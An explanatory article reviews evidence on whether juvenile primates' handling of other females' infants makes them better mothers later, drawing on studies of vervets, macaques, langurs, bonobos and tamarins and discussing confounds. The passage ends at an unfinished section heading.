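# Juvenile allomothering and how caregiving depends on experience

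## Allomothering and the learning-to-mother hypothesis

Allomothering is the care or handling of an infant by any member of its group other than its mother. The allomother may be an older sister, an aunt, a grandmother, an unrelated female, or a male, including the father. Elephants, lions, dolphins, bats and mongooses all allomother. Primates do so unusually often, and in several kinds of monkey, young females who have never given birth are the most eager to handle infants. This is puzzling because carrying an infant uses energy and the infant is not their own. The learning-to-mother hypothesis is that young females handle infants because the practice makes them more competent mothers later.

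Maternal competence is how well a mother holds, feeds and protects her infant. Researchers measure it by watching her behaviour or by recording whether the infant survives. These measures can give different results because an infant may survive despite clumsy care. Researchers also group females by breeding history. A nulliparous female has never given birth, a primiparous female has given birth once, and a multiparous female has given birth more than once.

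### Handling, and how much of it there is

Infant handling is any touching, holding or carrying of another's infant, whether or not it helps the infant. Boose, White and colleagues (2018) use this neutral term in *Infant handling in bonobos (Pan paniscus)* because some older terms, such as "babysitting" and "kidnapping", reflect guesses about what the behaviour is for.

The term "infant handling" covers very different behaviors. Dunayer and Berman (2018), in *Infant Handling Among Primates*, separate real care (long carries, giving food, occasionally nursing) from friendly contact that doesn't benefit infant or mother, such as nuzzling, grooming or a brief embrace. Handling can also be rough, as when an animal bites an infant, drags it along the ground or pulls it off its mother. A juvenile who strokes an infant while its mother holds it is handling it, but she practices little of what a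 mother does.

Baden's *Primate Allomaternal Care* reports that non-mothers provide care in 74% of the 154 primate species with data. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* gives a lower share, with mothers alone caring for infants in roughly half of the 300-odd living species. The two counts cover different sets of species and probably use different definitions of care.

Amounts tell more than a yes or no. Ross and MacLarnon (2000), in *The evolution of non-maternal care in anthropoid primates*, took all the time that anyone held or carried an infant and worked out how much of it fell to animals other than the mother. Dunayer and Berman give the averages by genus or group, and a selection runs like this:

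| Primates | Share of holding and carrying by non-mothers |
| --- | --- |
| Orangutans, gibbons | 0% |
| Baboons | 1.3% |
| Chimpanzees | 3.8% |
| Macaques | 3.9% (range 0–13%) |
| Patas monkeys | 10.3% |
| Guenons, here including vervets | 19.6% |
| Squirrel monkeys | 30% |
| Hanuman langurs | 33.2% |
| Colobus monkeys | 52% |
| Marmosets and tamarins | 63.2% (range 46.7–86.7%) |
| Owl monkeys | 91.5% |

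Macaques are interested in others' infants despite the low share of carrying. Dunayer and Berman cite a study of Japanese macaques by Schino and colleagues in which friendly handling ran at 17.8 events an hour. Carrying by allomothers stays near 4% in macaques because mothers restrict it. Most macaque females live under steep dominance hierarchies, and a low-ranking mother who lets go of her infant may not get it back from a female who outranks her. Among the leaf-eating colobine monkeys, where rank usually matters less, mothers let others take their newborns within hours of birth.

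Young females don't necessarily get practice even when animals other than the mother do much of the infant carrying. In owl monkeys, the father does most of it. In marmosets and tamarins, usually only one pair in a group breeds, twins are the norm, and the father and older offspring of both sexes all carry the infants.

### Where the hypothesis came from, and what would test it

In many primates, first-time mothers are less skilful than females that have given birth before, lose more infants and take longer to produce the next one. In 1971 Jane Lancaster, who studied wild vervet monkeys, described juvenile females' interest in infants as "play-mothering" and suggested that it prepared them for motherhood. In a 1976 review, Sarah Hrdy proposed that the young female acts selfishly, gaining skill while the infant and its mother bear the risk of her clumsiness. Stanford (1992) set out to test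 Hrdy's version in *Costs and benefits of allomothering in wild capped langurs (Presbytis pileata)*. Supporters pointed to how eagerly young females take infants in some species and how reluctantly mothers surrender them.

The learning-to-mother hypothesis makes evolutionary sense because primate infants grow slowly and each one is a large investment, so selection should favour making early mistakes with another mother's infant. *Comes the Child before Man* (Hrdy, 2004) lists practice as only one of many benefits a helper may gain, along with a safe place to mature, better standing in the group and a chance of inheriting a territory.

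The learning-to-mother hypothesis predicts that young nulliparous females will handle infants more than anyone else does, since they have the most to learn. It also predicts that females who handled infants more when young will rear their first infant more successfully than females who handled them less.

Most of the evidence concerns which animals handle infants most, which a researcher can record in a season or two, but it is poor evidence for learning. A young female has no infant of her own to look after and often lives beside her mother's newest baby, so she may handle infants often simply because she has the chance. Over five years, Boose and colleagues recorded 1,778 bouts of handling among bonobos at the Columbus Zoo in Ohio, 1,700 of them friendly. Juvenile and adolescent females handled infants much more than adult females did, which fits the learning-to-mother hypothesis, but juvenile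 males handled them almost as often as juvenile females, and males have no mothering to learn. The males' rate dropped sharply only in adolescence. Frequent handlers also received more support in fights from the infants' mothers, and in three of the five years handlers favoured relatives. The group was small, with only two or three juveniles of each sex, and the same observations lent some support to three separate explanations.

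The prediction about age sometimes fails. Stanford followed capped langurs, a colobine monkey, for 15 months in a Bangladeshi forest. Infants spent about a third of the daylight hours of their first month with an allomother, nearly always the same one, and all of these regular allomothers had already borne young. The study groups contained seven nulliparous females by the end, but none became a regular carrier. They showed little interest, and Stanford saw no sign that mothers were keeping them away. Allomothering in capped langurs can therefore hardly be for practice, though Stanford's observations don't show whether a young langur would learn anything from carrying an infant.

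Only the fate of first infants bears directly on learning, and studying it takes years. Researchers have to record how much each female handles infants as a juvenile and then wait for her to give birth. In many colobines there may be no comparison to make, because practically every female has handled infants before she has her own. Even a positive result, like the one Lynn Fairbanks published on captive vervets in 1990, has another possible explanation. A female with a strong natural interest in infants might handle more of them when young and also look after her own better, even if she learned nothing from the handling. Ruling this out requires some control over which females get the practice.

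### Spillover, and other reasons to handle an infant

The by-product hypothesis is close to a full rival to the learning-to-mother hypothesis. It holds that interest in others' infants has no function of its own. Mothers who respond quickly to their own infants raise more young, so selection favors females who are responsive to infants, and that responsiveness extends to infants that are not theirs. Dunayer and Berman treat this as a sort of null hypothesis that researchers must rule out before claiming that allomothering has any benefit.

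Spillover from maternal behavior would explain why females in many species handle infants more than males do, and why experienced mothers with nothing left to learn still do it. In some macaques and in chacma baboons, the adult females most attracted to infants are those nursing one of their own, which suggests that maternal hormones are involved. Handlers also seem to be attracted by an infant's small size, clumsy gait, large rounded face and, in some species, conspicuous coat, and their interest fades as these features disappear. Bonnet macaques handled one-month-old infants about eight times as often as six-month-olds.

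The behavior of young females is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. If pregnancy and birth prime the maternal response, females who have given birth should handle infants most, yet immature macaques often handle them more than adults do, as did the immature Columbus bonobos. A looser version, in which all females are responsive from an early age, is consistent with this but predicts very little about age. Spillover from mothering also doesn't explain why males of some species carry infants that are probably not their own, or why the infants of high-ranking mothers often attract the most attention. Dunayer and Berman add that it cannot explain why macaque and baboon mothers resist handlers. That objection seems weaker, since a mother has reason to guard her infant whatever the handler's motive.

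The by-product and learning hypotheses are less opposed than they look. Dunayer and Berman think that handling may have begun as a by-product and later acquired functions that differ between species. Even a female who handles infants for no adaptive reason might get better at it.

Other explanations propose benefits besides practice at mothering. According to kin selection, a handler benefits because the infants she helps are relatives who share her genes. Close kin do handle infants more in many species, though in others kinship makes no visible difference. According to the social-bond explanation, handling builds a relationship with the infant or its mother that later brings the handler tolerance or support. In earlier work, Dunayer and Berman found that by about six months of age, free-ranging rhesus infants had unusually strong ties to the animals that had handled them most, but only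 when handler and infant were maternal kin.

Allomothering may also exist because it relieves the mother. In Stanford's study, capped langur mothers spent 43% of their time feeding when another female had the infant and 32% when they had it themselves, although with only twelve infants the difference was not statistically significant. Across species, Ross and MacLarnon found that more help with carrying is associated with earlier weaning and higher birth rates. Another proposed explanation is competition, since a female who kidnaps or roughly handles a rival's infant may injure or kill a future competitor of her own young. Such harm does occur, but friendly handling is far too common for competition to be the general explanation. The Japanese macaques with 17.8 friendly events an hour had one abusive event an hour.

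### What experience might change, and which experience

Experience might make a female a better mother in several ways. It might teach her skills, such as how to lift a newborn and hold it where it can feed. It might make her more willing to care for an infant. Or it might only make her calmer, so that an unfamiliar infant no longer frightens her.

A mother can be willing to care for her infant without knowing how. Bard (2002), in *Primate Parenting*, describes Barbara, a chimpanzee who grew up at the Yerkes primate centre of Emory University with her own gentle, capable mother and later lived with other adults. Everyone expected her to cope when her first infant, Winston, was born in 1987. She leaned over him when he cried, stayed close and was visibly disturbed, but she never picked him up. After a few hours the staff moved him to the nursery. They then housed Barbara with Conan, a one-year-old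 temporarily away from his mother. He avoided her for two or three days and then rushed into her arms. Over the next three to five months she began to cradle him, let him nurse and gather him up before she moved. Three years later she had another baby, Kevin, and cradled him immediately.

This is only one animal, and Barbara was also older by then and had already given birth once, so the months with Conan are not the only possible cause. Still, she had been as solicitous towards Winston as she was towards Conan, but had lacked the ability to act on it. Fear produces a different failure, in which macaques raised in isolation may back away from their own newborns and threaten them.

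The importance of a mother's calm and skill to her infant's survival depends on the species. A newborn rhesus monkey can cling, climb on its mother's body and suckle, so it can survive if she is calm enough to tolerate it. A newborn chimpanzee can grip for only a few seconds at a time and cannot support its own weight until it is at least two months old, so it dies unless its mother picks it up and keeps holding it. Infant survival can therefore mostly reflect a mother's tolerance in rhesus monkeys and her skill in chimpanzees.

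"Experience" can also mean several things. A young female may practise looking after an infant, watch others do it, have received good care from her own mother, or have grown up with companions. Bard argues that in chimpanzees neither being mothered nor watching is enough by itself, and that hands-on contact with a younger animal may be crucial. Some monkeys do not fit that pattern. Rhesus females who had been able to watch competent mothers, even through a plexiglass barrier, were less likely to reject their own newborns. In Java macaques, plenty of contact with peers seems to be enough for adequate mothering.

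A young female in a wild group usually has a mother and playmates, sees infants every day, and in many species eventually carries one. Because she gets these experiences together, watching her grow up cannot show which of them affect how she later cares for infants. Much of the evidence therefore comes from captive colonies, where people have withheld particular kinds of experience, sometimes as an experiment and sometimes just because of how they housed the animals.

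## Vervets, langurs and macaques: does handling infants when young make better mothers?

Vervets provide the strongest evidence for the learning-to-mother hypothesis. In the wild groups that Lancaster watched, young females with no infants of their own held and carried newborns. According to Stanford, Lancaster thought that a young female's chance of getting hold of an infant depended more on the mother's permission than on kinship. Struhsaker (1971), in *Social behaviour of mother and infant vervet monkeys (Cercopithecus aethiops)*, reported that immature females came into contact with a female much more often once she gave birth, and paid a lot of attention to the newborn. Sashaw (2012), in *Maternal Strategies in Vervet Monkeys*, found that other group members handled the infants of free-ranging South African vervets mainly in the first couple of months, so a juvenile gets her practice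 in short bursts after births.

### Carrying skill and first infants

Practice seems to improve how young female vervets carry infants. Meaney, Lozos and Stewart (1990) scored how much infants clung when carried by females who had never given birth, and how much the females had to support them. Dunayer and Berman report that after one season of carrying experience, the infants clung more and the females supported them less. When an infant holds on by itself, the carrier can use her arms for walking and climbing.

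However, these females were also a season older, and a bigger juvenile is probably easier to cling to even if she has learned nothing. Maestripieri (1994), in *Social Structure, Infant Handling, and Mothering Styles in Group-Living Old World Monkeys*, equally fairly cites the same study as evidence that older nulliparous females are more competent than younger ones. Comparing females of the same age with and without a season of carrying would come closer to isolating the effect of practice. Carrying is also only part of mothering, since a juvenile can hand the infant back when it is hungry.

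Fairbanks (1990) went further by following young captive female vervets until they had infants of their own. Those who had spent more time carrying infants when immature were more likely to rear their first live-born infant successfully. Counting only live births makes sense, since practice with other females' infants would not prevent a stillbirth. Maestripieri and Roney (2006), in *Evolutionary developmental psychology*, add that the experienced first-time mothers were also more likely to be competent, so the evidence is not limited to infant survival.

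Handling infants also has drawbacks for young vervets. Dunayer and Berman cite Fairbanks as reporting that protective mothers attack handlers and that handlers have less time for other social activities. If juveniles keep handling infants despite these drawbacks, they probably benefit somehow, although better mothering later is only one possible benefit.

### How the correlation could arise without learning

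The juveniles and mothers, not Fairbanks, determined which juveniles carried infants, so the females who carried infants a lot may have differed from the others before they handled any. They may have been more interested in infants, had more friends, or been healthier.

Health matters because first-time mothers lose infants for reasons unrelated to skill. Arlet, Veromann-Jürgenson and colleagues (2019), in *Maternal Care in Free-Ranging Arboreal Grey-Cheeked Mangabeys (Lophocebus albigena johnstoni)*, cite a review in which the infants of younger or first-time mothers survived less well in 15 of 21 primate studies. They list several causes besides inexperience. Young mothers are often still growing, so they have to balance feeding themselves against caring for the infant. They are smaller, so carrying a growing infant takes more effort. Their milk may be poorer or scarcer. In rhesus macaques,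 according to Arlet (2014), the energy in a female's milk increases as she gets older, stops growing and has more pregnancies. A juvenile who is large and well fed for her age might therefore have energy to spare for carrying other females' infants, and later make better milk for her own.

Age and experience are hard to separate, even when researchers try. Arlet and colleagues watched 13 mangabey mothers in Uganda for six months. The experienced mothers carried their infants nearly twice as often as the first-time mothers and groomed them almost three times as often, and the statistical analysis attributed most such differences to parity (whether a female had given birth before) rather than age. But all four first-time mothers were seven or eight years old, and only one of the nine experienced mothers was that young, so the analysis had little basis for separating the two. Roura Torres (2025)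 had a much larger sample of wild mandrills, 68 infants and 46 mothers over eight years, and found that older, multiparous females groomed and held their infants more than younger, inexperienced ones, but this comparison doesn't separate age from experience either.

ASU News' *Decades of data show age plays an important role in primate reproduction* (2025) reports that, surprisingly, the infants of young mothers survived better than others in records of wild geladas, a baboon-like monkey of the Ethiopian highlands. So we can't simply treat the poor record of first-time mothers in many species as a measure of how much they still had to learn.

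Dunayer and Berman note that protective mothers tolerate handling by close associates more readily than by others. Milius, writing in *Science News*, describes field research on vervets and mangabeys in which females groomed a mother in return for access to her infant. A mangabey mother received about ten minutes of grooming when her newborn was the only infant in the group, whereas the mother of another lone infant, almost three months old, received less than four. Mothers received less grooming in return for access when more females gave birth. A juvenile who was close to the mothers in her group, or who groomed them a lot, could therefore get more time with infants, regardless of her talent for handling them.

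Those connections could then help her own infant. Among the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park, a mother's ties to other females predicted infant survival better than her rank, her male allies or having family nearby, according to Duke University's 2025 account of more than 30 years of records. If her connections were halfway below the average, her infant's chance of survival fell to 75%, and the effect lasted until about weaning, at age five. Among the baboons of Amboseli in Kenya, the females who spent the most time grooming and sitting near others had the highest infant survival, according to earlier work that Creighton (2025) re-evaluates. Nobody has shown that this explains Fairbanks's result, and her animals lived in captivity, where a mother needs less protection. But friendship is a serious alternative explanation, and it could make practice appear to have a large effect even if it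 had none.

### An invented colony

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a colony raises 40 young females, 20 well connected and 20 poorly connected, and that they learn nothing from carrying infants. The well-connected females rear 75% of their first infants and the others rear 25%, only because of the difference in support. Mothers hand their infants mostly to friends, so 16 of the 20 well-connected juveniles carry infants a lot, but only 4 of the 20 poorly connected ones do.

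| Invented colony | First infants surviving: mother had carried a lot | First infants surviving: mother had carried little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well connected | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Poorly connected | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All females | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Carrying makes no difference to a first infant's survival among either well-connected or poorly connected females. But a researcher who recorded only carrying and survival would see survival rates of 65% against 35%, and might well conclude that practice nearly doubles a first infant's chances.

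If connections were irrelevant in another colony and practice really did raise survival from 35% to 65%, the totals would still be 13 of 20 and 7 of 20. The totals alone therefore can't distinguish the two colonies.

If the researcher had also recorded friendships, she could compare females with similar friendships, and the false effect would disappear. This only works for traits that someone thought to measure and could. Grooming partners are easy to count, and weight is easy to record in captivity. A juvenile's temperament is much harder to measure, particularly if the best sign of it is how much she handles infants.

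A cleaner solution is to assign practice at random. Half of the well-connected juveniles and half of the poorly connected ones would get infants to carry, and the rest would live in similar groups without access to infants. In the colony where only connections matter, 10 of 20 first infants would then survive with or without practice, while in the colony where practice matters, 13 would still survive with it and 7 without. Even so, 40 females would be too few to rule out chance. If practice had no effect and 20 of the 40 infants survived, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

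Another useful group would be juveniles who live beside infants and can watch mothers with them but cannot touch them. If these juveniles later mothered as well as those who had carried infants, the benefit would not depend on hands-on practice. Researchers would also have to record how each new mother held and fed her infant, because they couldn't tell from survival alone whether she was skilful or merely calm or producing plenty of milk.

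An easier approach would be to compare females who were juveniles when their group had many newborns with those who were juveniles when it had hardly any. That difference has little to do with how keen or popular each female is. The comparison could still mislead, because a year with few births may be a hungry year, and hunger could stunt the juveniles as well as leave them with fewer infants to carry.

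### Species that do not fit

Bonnet macaques are the most direct contrary case, because Joan Silk (1999) looked at the same outcome as Fairbanks. According to Dunayer and Berman, Silk found no relationship between how much a female had handled infants and how successfully she later reared her own. The few juveniles whose first infants survived had handled infants less often than the others.

Later authors disagree about what Silk found. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging may help young female Tibetan macaques Macaca thibetana learn to be a mother*, cite the same study as showing that the firstborns of bonnet macaque females who had handled infants more survived better. Dunayer and Berman's version seems more likely, because they describe the result in detail and discuss why it looks counterintuitive, and because Silk's study is often cited in support of the by-product hypothesis.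 Zhang and colleagues also cite a positive result for Barbary macaques. If that citation is accurate, macaques as a group are a weaker counterexample than they seem.

With so few surviving firstborns, the reversed direction in Silk's data may well be noise, so it is too weak to show that handling makes bonnet macaques worse mothers. The lack of a positive correlation is more interesting, because it is some evidence against both the learning-to-mother hypothesis and the idea that some juveniles are simply better at everything. Bonnet macaques have easier access to infants whose mothers rank below them, so high-ranking juveniles should handle more. They should also have some advantages as mothers, so rank could have produced a positive correlation even without any effect of learning.

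In Hanuman langurs, Scollay and DeBold (1980) found that juvenile females did most of the handling, as the hypothesis predicts, but that the handling seemed to get worse with age and experience. Older juveniles and adults treated infants more aggressively and carried them less adeptly. If carrying improved with practice, they should have been more adept. Maestripieri notes that females begin handling infants when they are only three months old, so they have plenty of opportunity to learn.

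Other langur observations conflict with this. Maestripieri cites Hrdy's 1977 work on the species as showing that, among females who have not yet given birth, the older ones are more competent than the younger. He also cites evidence that experienced langur mothers abused other females' infants more than twice as often as nulliparous females did. These same mothers could handle their own infants well. So an older langur may handle an infant roughly because she doesn't much care what happens to it, in which case her skill with another female's infant is a poor guide to how she would treat her own. Scollay and DeBold's result counts against the idea that langurs improve steadily, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing from early handling, because the study didn't examine how the same juveniles later reared their firstborns.

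Japanese macaques change in a similar way. Maestripieri quotes Hiraiwa's finding that females cared less for others' infants once they had given birth themselves, and became more aggressive towards those infants with each further birth.

Hsu and colleagues (2015) found that immature females were not the main handlers of infants among Formosan macaques, contrary to an earlier prediction. Experienced females were strongly attracted to infants, especially while nursing their own, and kinship made no visible difference. This is hard to explain if handling exists mainly to give beginners practice. The finding is little help in judging whether young Formosan macaques that do handle infants become better mothers, since handling can benefit the young even if adults do it too.

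### Is touching an infant practice?

Dunayer and Berman respond to the macaque results by arguing that most macaques and baboons touch and nuzzle infants but seldom carry them, so a juvenile may get little useful practice. If so, we shouldn't expect her handling record to predict how well she mothers.

This reply is reasonable, and it fits the contrast with vervets, which carry other females' infants much more than most macaques do. It could explain why Silk found no benefit, but not a real disadvantage for frequent handlers, if there is one. It also doesn't apply to Hanuman langurs, because non-mothers in that species do about a third of all the holding and carrying.

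The reply also removes some of the evidence for the hypothesis. Immature female rhesus and Japanese macaques are especially eager to handle infants, and supporters cite this as evidence that handling teaches mothering. If macaque handling is too superficial to teach anything, that eagerness must have some other explanation. Supporters can't consistently exempt macaques from the prediction about later mothering and also use their eagerness as support.

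Researchers could test whether juveniles learn to mother by carrying infants if they recorded how long each juvenile carried infants by herself, separately from how often she touched them. If so, a macaque who occasionally got an infant away from its mother should later be a better mother than one who only nuzzled infants, even if the second handled them far more often. Across species, the benefit of early handling should grow with the amount of carrying. One positive result in vervets and one null result in bonnet macaques are too few to show such a trend.

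Tibetan macaques are an odd test of the same idea because much of their infant handling is a ritual. In "bridging", two animals sit facing each other and lift an infant between them, one holding its shoulders and the other its hips, often while chattering their teeth. Zhang and colleagues followed eight adult and five subadult females at Mount Huangshan in China and recorded 248 bridges between females. Mothers received bridging from subadults about 1.25 times an hour and from adults 0.34 times. Two of the five firstborn infants survived beyond three months. The mothers of those two had bridged 1.98 times an hour on average, compared with 0.38 for the mothers of the three that died.

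Zhang and colleagues present the survival result as anecdotal but still conclude that their study supports the learning-to-mother hypothesis. The survival result deserves even less weight than that. If survival had nothing to do with bridging, the two surviving infants would still belong to the two most frequent bridgers one time in ten. Survival could also have raised the bridging rate, unless the comparison uses only bridging from before the birth. The females started 0.036 bridges an hour before they gave birth and 1.10 an hour afterwards, and mothers often used their own infants, which a female whose infant had died could no longer do.

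Bridging doesn't look much like practice either, because the mother never let anyone take her infant completely away during a bridge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the touching and licking imitate maternal behavior and may improve a young female's skills, but they also found that females groomed each other more after bridging, which fits a social function at least as well.

### Counting handlers and following mothers

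Much of the remaining evidence comes from studies of which animals handle infants. Förster and Cords (2005), in *Socialization of infant blue monkeys (Cercopithecus mitis stuhlmanni)*, followed 12 wild infants through their first six months. Large juvenile females regularly looked after them, while adult females rarely did, and infants away from their mothers generally avoided other adult females. Förster and Cords take this as support for the idea that young females are practicing mothering. It's better support than macaque nuzzling, since the juveniles were acting as caretakers. But the study measured the infants' social lives and did not follow how those juveniles later reared their own young.

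The same goes for bonobos, although Boose and colleagues have one result that is relevant to a possible mechanism. According to Dunayer and Berman's summary, handling an infant raised levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonding, in juvenile and adolescent handlers but not in other handlers. This response may make contact more rewarding for a young bonobo or strengthen her bond with the infant, and either effect might make her more willing to care for an infant later. But neither would teach her how to hold one, and a rise in oxytocin after handling isn't evidence of a lasting change.

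Maestripieri gives a reason to think early interest in infants matters, even without data on later mothering. In many monkeys, females become interested in infants long before they can breed. If they only needed to respond to their own young, the hormones of pregnancy and birth could trigger that interest, as they do in some other mammals. A need for long practice would explain why the interest appears so early, at least in species whose infants depend on their mothers for a long time. Maestripieri and Roney add that by the end of their first year, female rhesus macaques show more interest in infants than males do, even though mothers treat sons and daughters alike at that age. The sex difference therefore probably doesn't come from upbringing.

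This is a decent argument that selection has shaped early interest in infants, but a weaker one that this interest leads to better mothering. Rhesus macaques are one of the clearest examples of the early interest, yet Dunayer and Berman think they are among the animals that get little useful practice.

Recent field studies have added more species, mostly on the question of who does the handling:

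- **Mountain gorillas.** The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund describes an analysis of eight years of data on 13 groups. In 25,600 hours of observation there were 1,240 cases of females handling infants that weren't theirs, or about one every 20 hours. Relatives of the mother and females who had not yet had young did it more often.
- **Phayre's leaf monkeys.** In *Costs and benefits of allomaternal care to mothers and others* (2024), immature females were the most active handlers in a wild population. The authors suggest practice at mothering as a possible reason.
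- **Rwenzori colobus.** *Fruit Availability and Maternal Energy Expenditure Associated With Infant Independence* (2025) covers 29 wild infants. Non-mothers had the infant in 15.6% of the observations with a known handler. Adult females accounted for 7.5% and subadult females for only 4.6%.

The colobus figures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear, because they depend on how many adult and subadult females each group contained. A single subadult could handle infants more than any one adult and still do less of the handling than the adults combined. Handling also varied widely between infants, with non-mothers handling one infant in 3.7% of its observations and another in 77.1%.

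These three studies show where practice is available and who gets it, but not whether it improves later mothering. *Post-mortem infant-directed behaviours in wild Guinea baboons* (2026) mentions an extension of the practice hypothesis, in which nulliparous females handle other females' dead infants to gain experience in mothering. A dead infant can't cling or feed, so it's hard to see what these females would learn from it about an infant's grip or appetite.

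### What infants risk

Dunayer and Berman note that practicing on a live infant can harm it. A clumsy juvenile may injure the infant, and a handler who keeps it too long interrupts its suckling or reduces its mother's milk supply. In some populations, mothers refuse to hand infants to inexperienced juveniles, as one would expect if the danger were real. Hrdy's version of the learning-to-mother hypothesis depends on this risk to infants.

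The best evidence of serious harm, though, points to experienced females. Maestripieri argues that inexperience can't explain why a female who is careful with her own infant slaps or bites someone else's. In macaques, females with young of their own were the most aggressive towards other females' infants. The attacks peak in an infant's first weeks, when its own mother hardly ever rejects it, so they don't look like ordinary maternal discipline. Across several species, the usual victims are unrelated female infants of low-ranking mothers. Maestripieri interprets this as competition between females, aimed at the infants whose mothers are least able to retaliate.

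Silk found in 1980 that aggression from adult female bonnet macaques was associated with lower survival among the infants of low-ranking mothers. Kidnapping is dangerous for these infants because their mothers may not get them back in time to nurse them.

In her captive vervets, Fairbanks found no association between how much others carried an infant, on average, and whether it died. This is mildly reassuring about young allomothers, but Maestripieri points out that carrying isn't the same as harassment, so nobody should expect it to kill many infants. He adds that captivity is safer than the wild, and staff can step in when something goes wrong.

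Even gentle handling may not keep a small infant alive once it is separated from its mother. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) describes an infant, Rouille, that another bonobo picked up after a violent clash between two wild groups. The mother, Rose, did not try to take it back, which is unusual. An adult female called Chapman eventually got hold of the infant, cared for it and carried it alive for a full day, then carried its body after it died. The clash may already have doomed Rouille, so this is not a clear case of death by handling.

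Maestripieri thinks these risks explain why some monkey mothers share their infants and others cling to them. In his account, mothers are more restrictive in species where abuse makes up a larger share of other females' behavior towards infants. If he is right, a juvenile macaque who is gentle and eager to learn may still get little practice, because aggressive adult females make it dangerous for mothers to let go of their infants.

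## Marmosets and tamarins: captive colonies and a wild population compared

Marmoset and tamarin mothers let others take their infants far more readily than macaque mothers do, because they need the help. Cotton-top tamarins, which live only in northern Colombia, weigh about half a kilogram and usually bear twins that together weigh nearly a fifth as much as their mother. Savage, Forero-Sánchez and Rasmussen write in *Cotton-top Tamarin* that a female cannot rear twins alone. Her family starts carrying them within days of the birth, and captive males may lose up to 10% of their body weight doing it. A young tamarin who stays with her family therefore gets real practice at carrying infants.

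### Who got the practice in captivity

Juveniles and mothers decided who carried infants in Fairbanks's vervet colony, but in marmoset and tamarin colonies people often determined this, usually without meaning to. Charles Snowdon, a psychologist who began breeding cotton-top tamarins at the University of Wisconsin in 1978, recalled in a 2011 lecture that most biologists breeding the species in the 1970s believed parenting skills were innate and saw no harm in taking young animals from their families early and pairing them up.

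A captive cotton-top female typically gives birth every 28 weeks. A daughter who left at five months would never have lived with a younger sibling, while one who stayed for a year and a half would usually have lived with two younger litters. This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than an experimenter sort animals into groups. If a keeper moved the first daughter out to fill an empty cage, her lack of practice would not reflect her interest in infants or her number of companions.

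The sorting still wasn't random. Some daughters who stayed at home got no practice because their parents had stopped breeding or neglected every new litter. Daughters of neglectful parents might have inherited whatever caused the neglect.

A female removed early loses her family as well as access to infants, and she may start breeding younger. Captive females who live with their families reach puberty at 15 to 17 months, but one who leaves at nine months to live with an unrelated male can show hormonal signs of puberty at 10 or 11 months. Colony mothers without experience of infants may therefore often have been immature as well.

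### Inexperienced mothers in two species

Tardif, Richter and Carson (1984), in *Effects of sibling‐rearing experience on future reproductive success*, compared mothers who had helped to rear younger siblings with mothers who had not, in cotton-tops and a related species, common marmosets. In both species, experienced mothers lost fewer infants. Among inexperienced mothers, 50–60% of the marmosets' infants survived, but none of the cotton-tops' did. Tardif and colleagues concluded that cotton-tops need to have helped with siblings in order to mother adequately, and that common marmosets do not. Whether a cotton-top father had helped with siblings made no difference to the survival of his young.

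The strength of that zero as evidence depends on how many mothers it comes from. If inexperienced mothers really had an even chance of rearing their young, five of them would all fail about one time in 32, and ten would all fail about one time in 1,000. The relevant count is of mothers rather than infants, because a mother who neglects one twin will often neglect the other, and one bad mother can lose several litters in a row.

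Snowdon, Savage and McConnell (1985), in *A breeding colony of cotton-top tamarins (Saguinus oedipus)*, reported a result in the same direction, with higher mortality among the infants of females who had not cared for infants when young. In that colony, 62% of infants survived their first year, even though 91% of the breeding females came from the first and second laboratory-born generations. Captive birth alone therefore did not prevent females from having infants that survived.

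In their species chapter, which reviews later colony work, Savage and colleagues write that cotton-tops of either sex that never got to look after infants often abuse or kill their own. They say an animal needs only a small amount of experience, "at least one, but ideally two sets of litters".

Mothers also fail for different reasons. Barbara, the chimpanzee who hovered over her crying newborn and never picked it up, seemed willing but unskilled. A tamarin who attacks her infant has a different problem, which living with younger siblings may prevent simply by making newborns familiar. Because others do much of the carrying, a tamarin mother may not need much skill beyond letting the twins cling and nurse. As with the vervets, we can't tell from survival figures whether experience makes mothers more skilled or just calmer around infants.

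### Mates, age and helpers

The colony at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Tardif worked, kept cotton-tops for research on viruses and cancer. At one stage, about 80% of the offspring of its colony-born females died. These mothers may have lacked practice with siblings, but they may also have had inexperienced mates or started breeding too young. If so, a competent partner or another year of growth might have helped as much as practice. However, Tardif and colleagues' finding on fathers counts against the idea that inexperienced mates were to blame.

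Savage and colleagues report in their species chapter that captive pairs often reject their first litter, whether or not they had cared for infant siblings before. They attribute this partly to a lack of helpers, since many first-time breeders in captivity are newly formed pairs. Perhaps rejection is so common among pairs without helpers that experience makes little difference.

Some physiological evidence supports the idea that fathers change with experience. Ziegler and colleagues measured hormones in the urine of male cotton-top tamarins whose mates were pregnant. Over the last two months of the pregnancy, hormones including prolactin, which is associated with parental care, rose in males who had been through several births but not in less experienced males. But these males had gained their experience as fathers, so the result doesn't show the effect of carrying younger siblings. More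 experienced fathers are presumably also older, so age may explain some of the difference.

Bardi, Petto and Lee-Parritz (2001), in *Parental failure in captive cotton-top tamarins (Saguinus Oedipus)*, looked for the smallest set of variables that would predict what happened to an infant, and found seven. The most important was the presence of helpers who could share the carrying. Others included the mother's experience, the size of the litter and the health of both parents. Neglect and abuse followed different patterns.

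The effect of helpers is also hard to measure in a colony. A captive pair usually gets helpers by rearing them, so a pair with three helpers has already shown that it can keep infants alive. Good parents would therefore have more helpers and lose fewer infants even if the helpers did nothing useful. The same problem arises with the well-connected vervets.

Price and McGrew (1990), in *Cotton‐top tamarins (Saguinus (o.) oedipus) in a semi‐naturalistic captive colony*, describe a colony that stopped breaking up its families. For six and a half years, it kept its tamarins in groups like those in the wild, and the young stayed with their families until they had lived with several sets of younger siblings. Parents reared 69% of the 124 infants to adulthood, the best result for the species up to then, and rarely neglected an infant.

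The practice that the young got may have helped make them good parents, but the animals also had plenty of space and were handled as little as possible, and breeding pairs stayed with their helpers. Price and McGrew lean towards the natural make-up of the groups as the cause. Their colony shows that captive cotton-tops can be good parents, but it doesn't show which change made them so, because everything changed at once and there was no comparison group.

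### Twenty years in a Colombian forest

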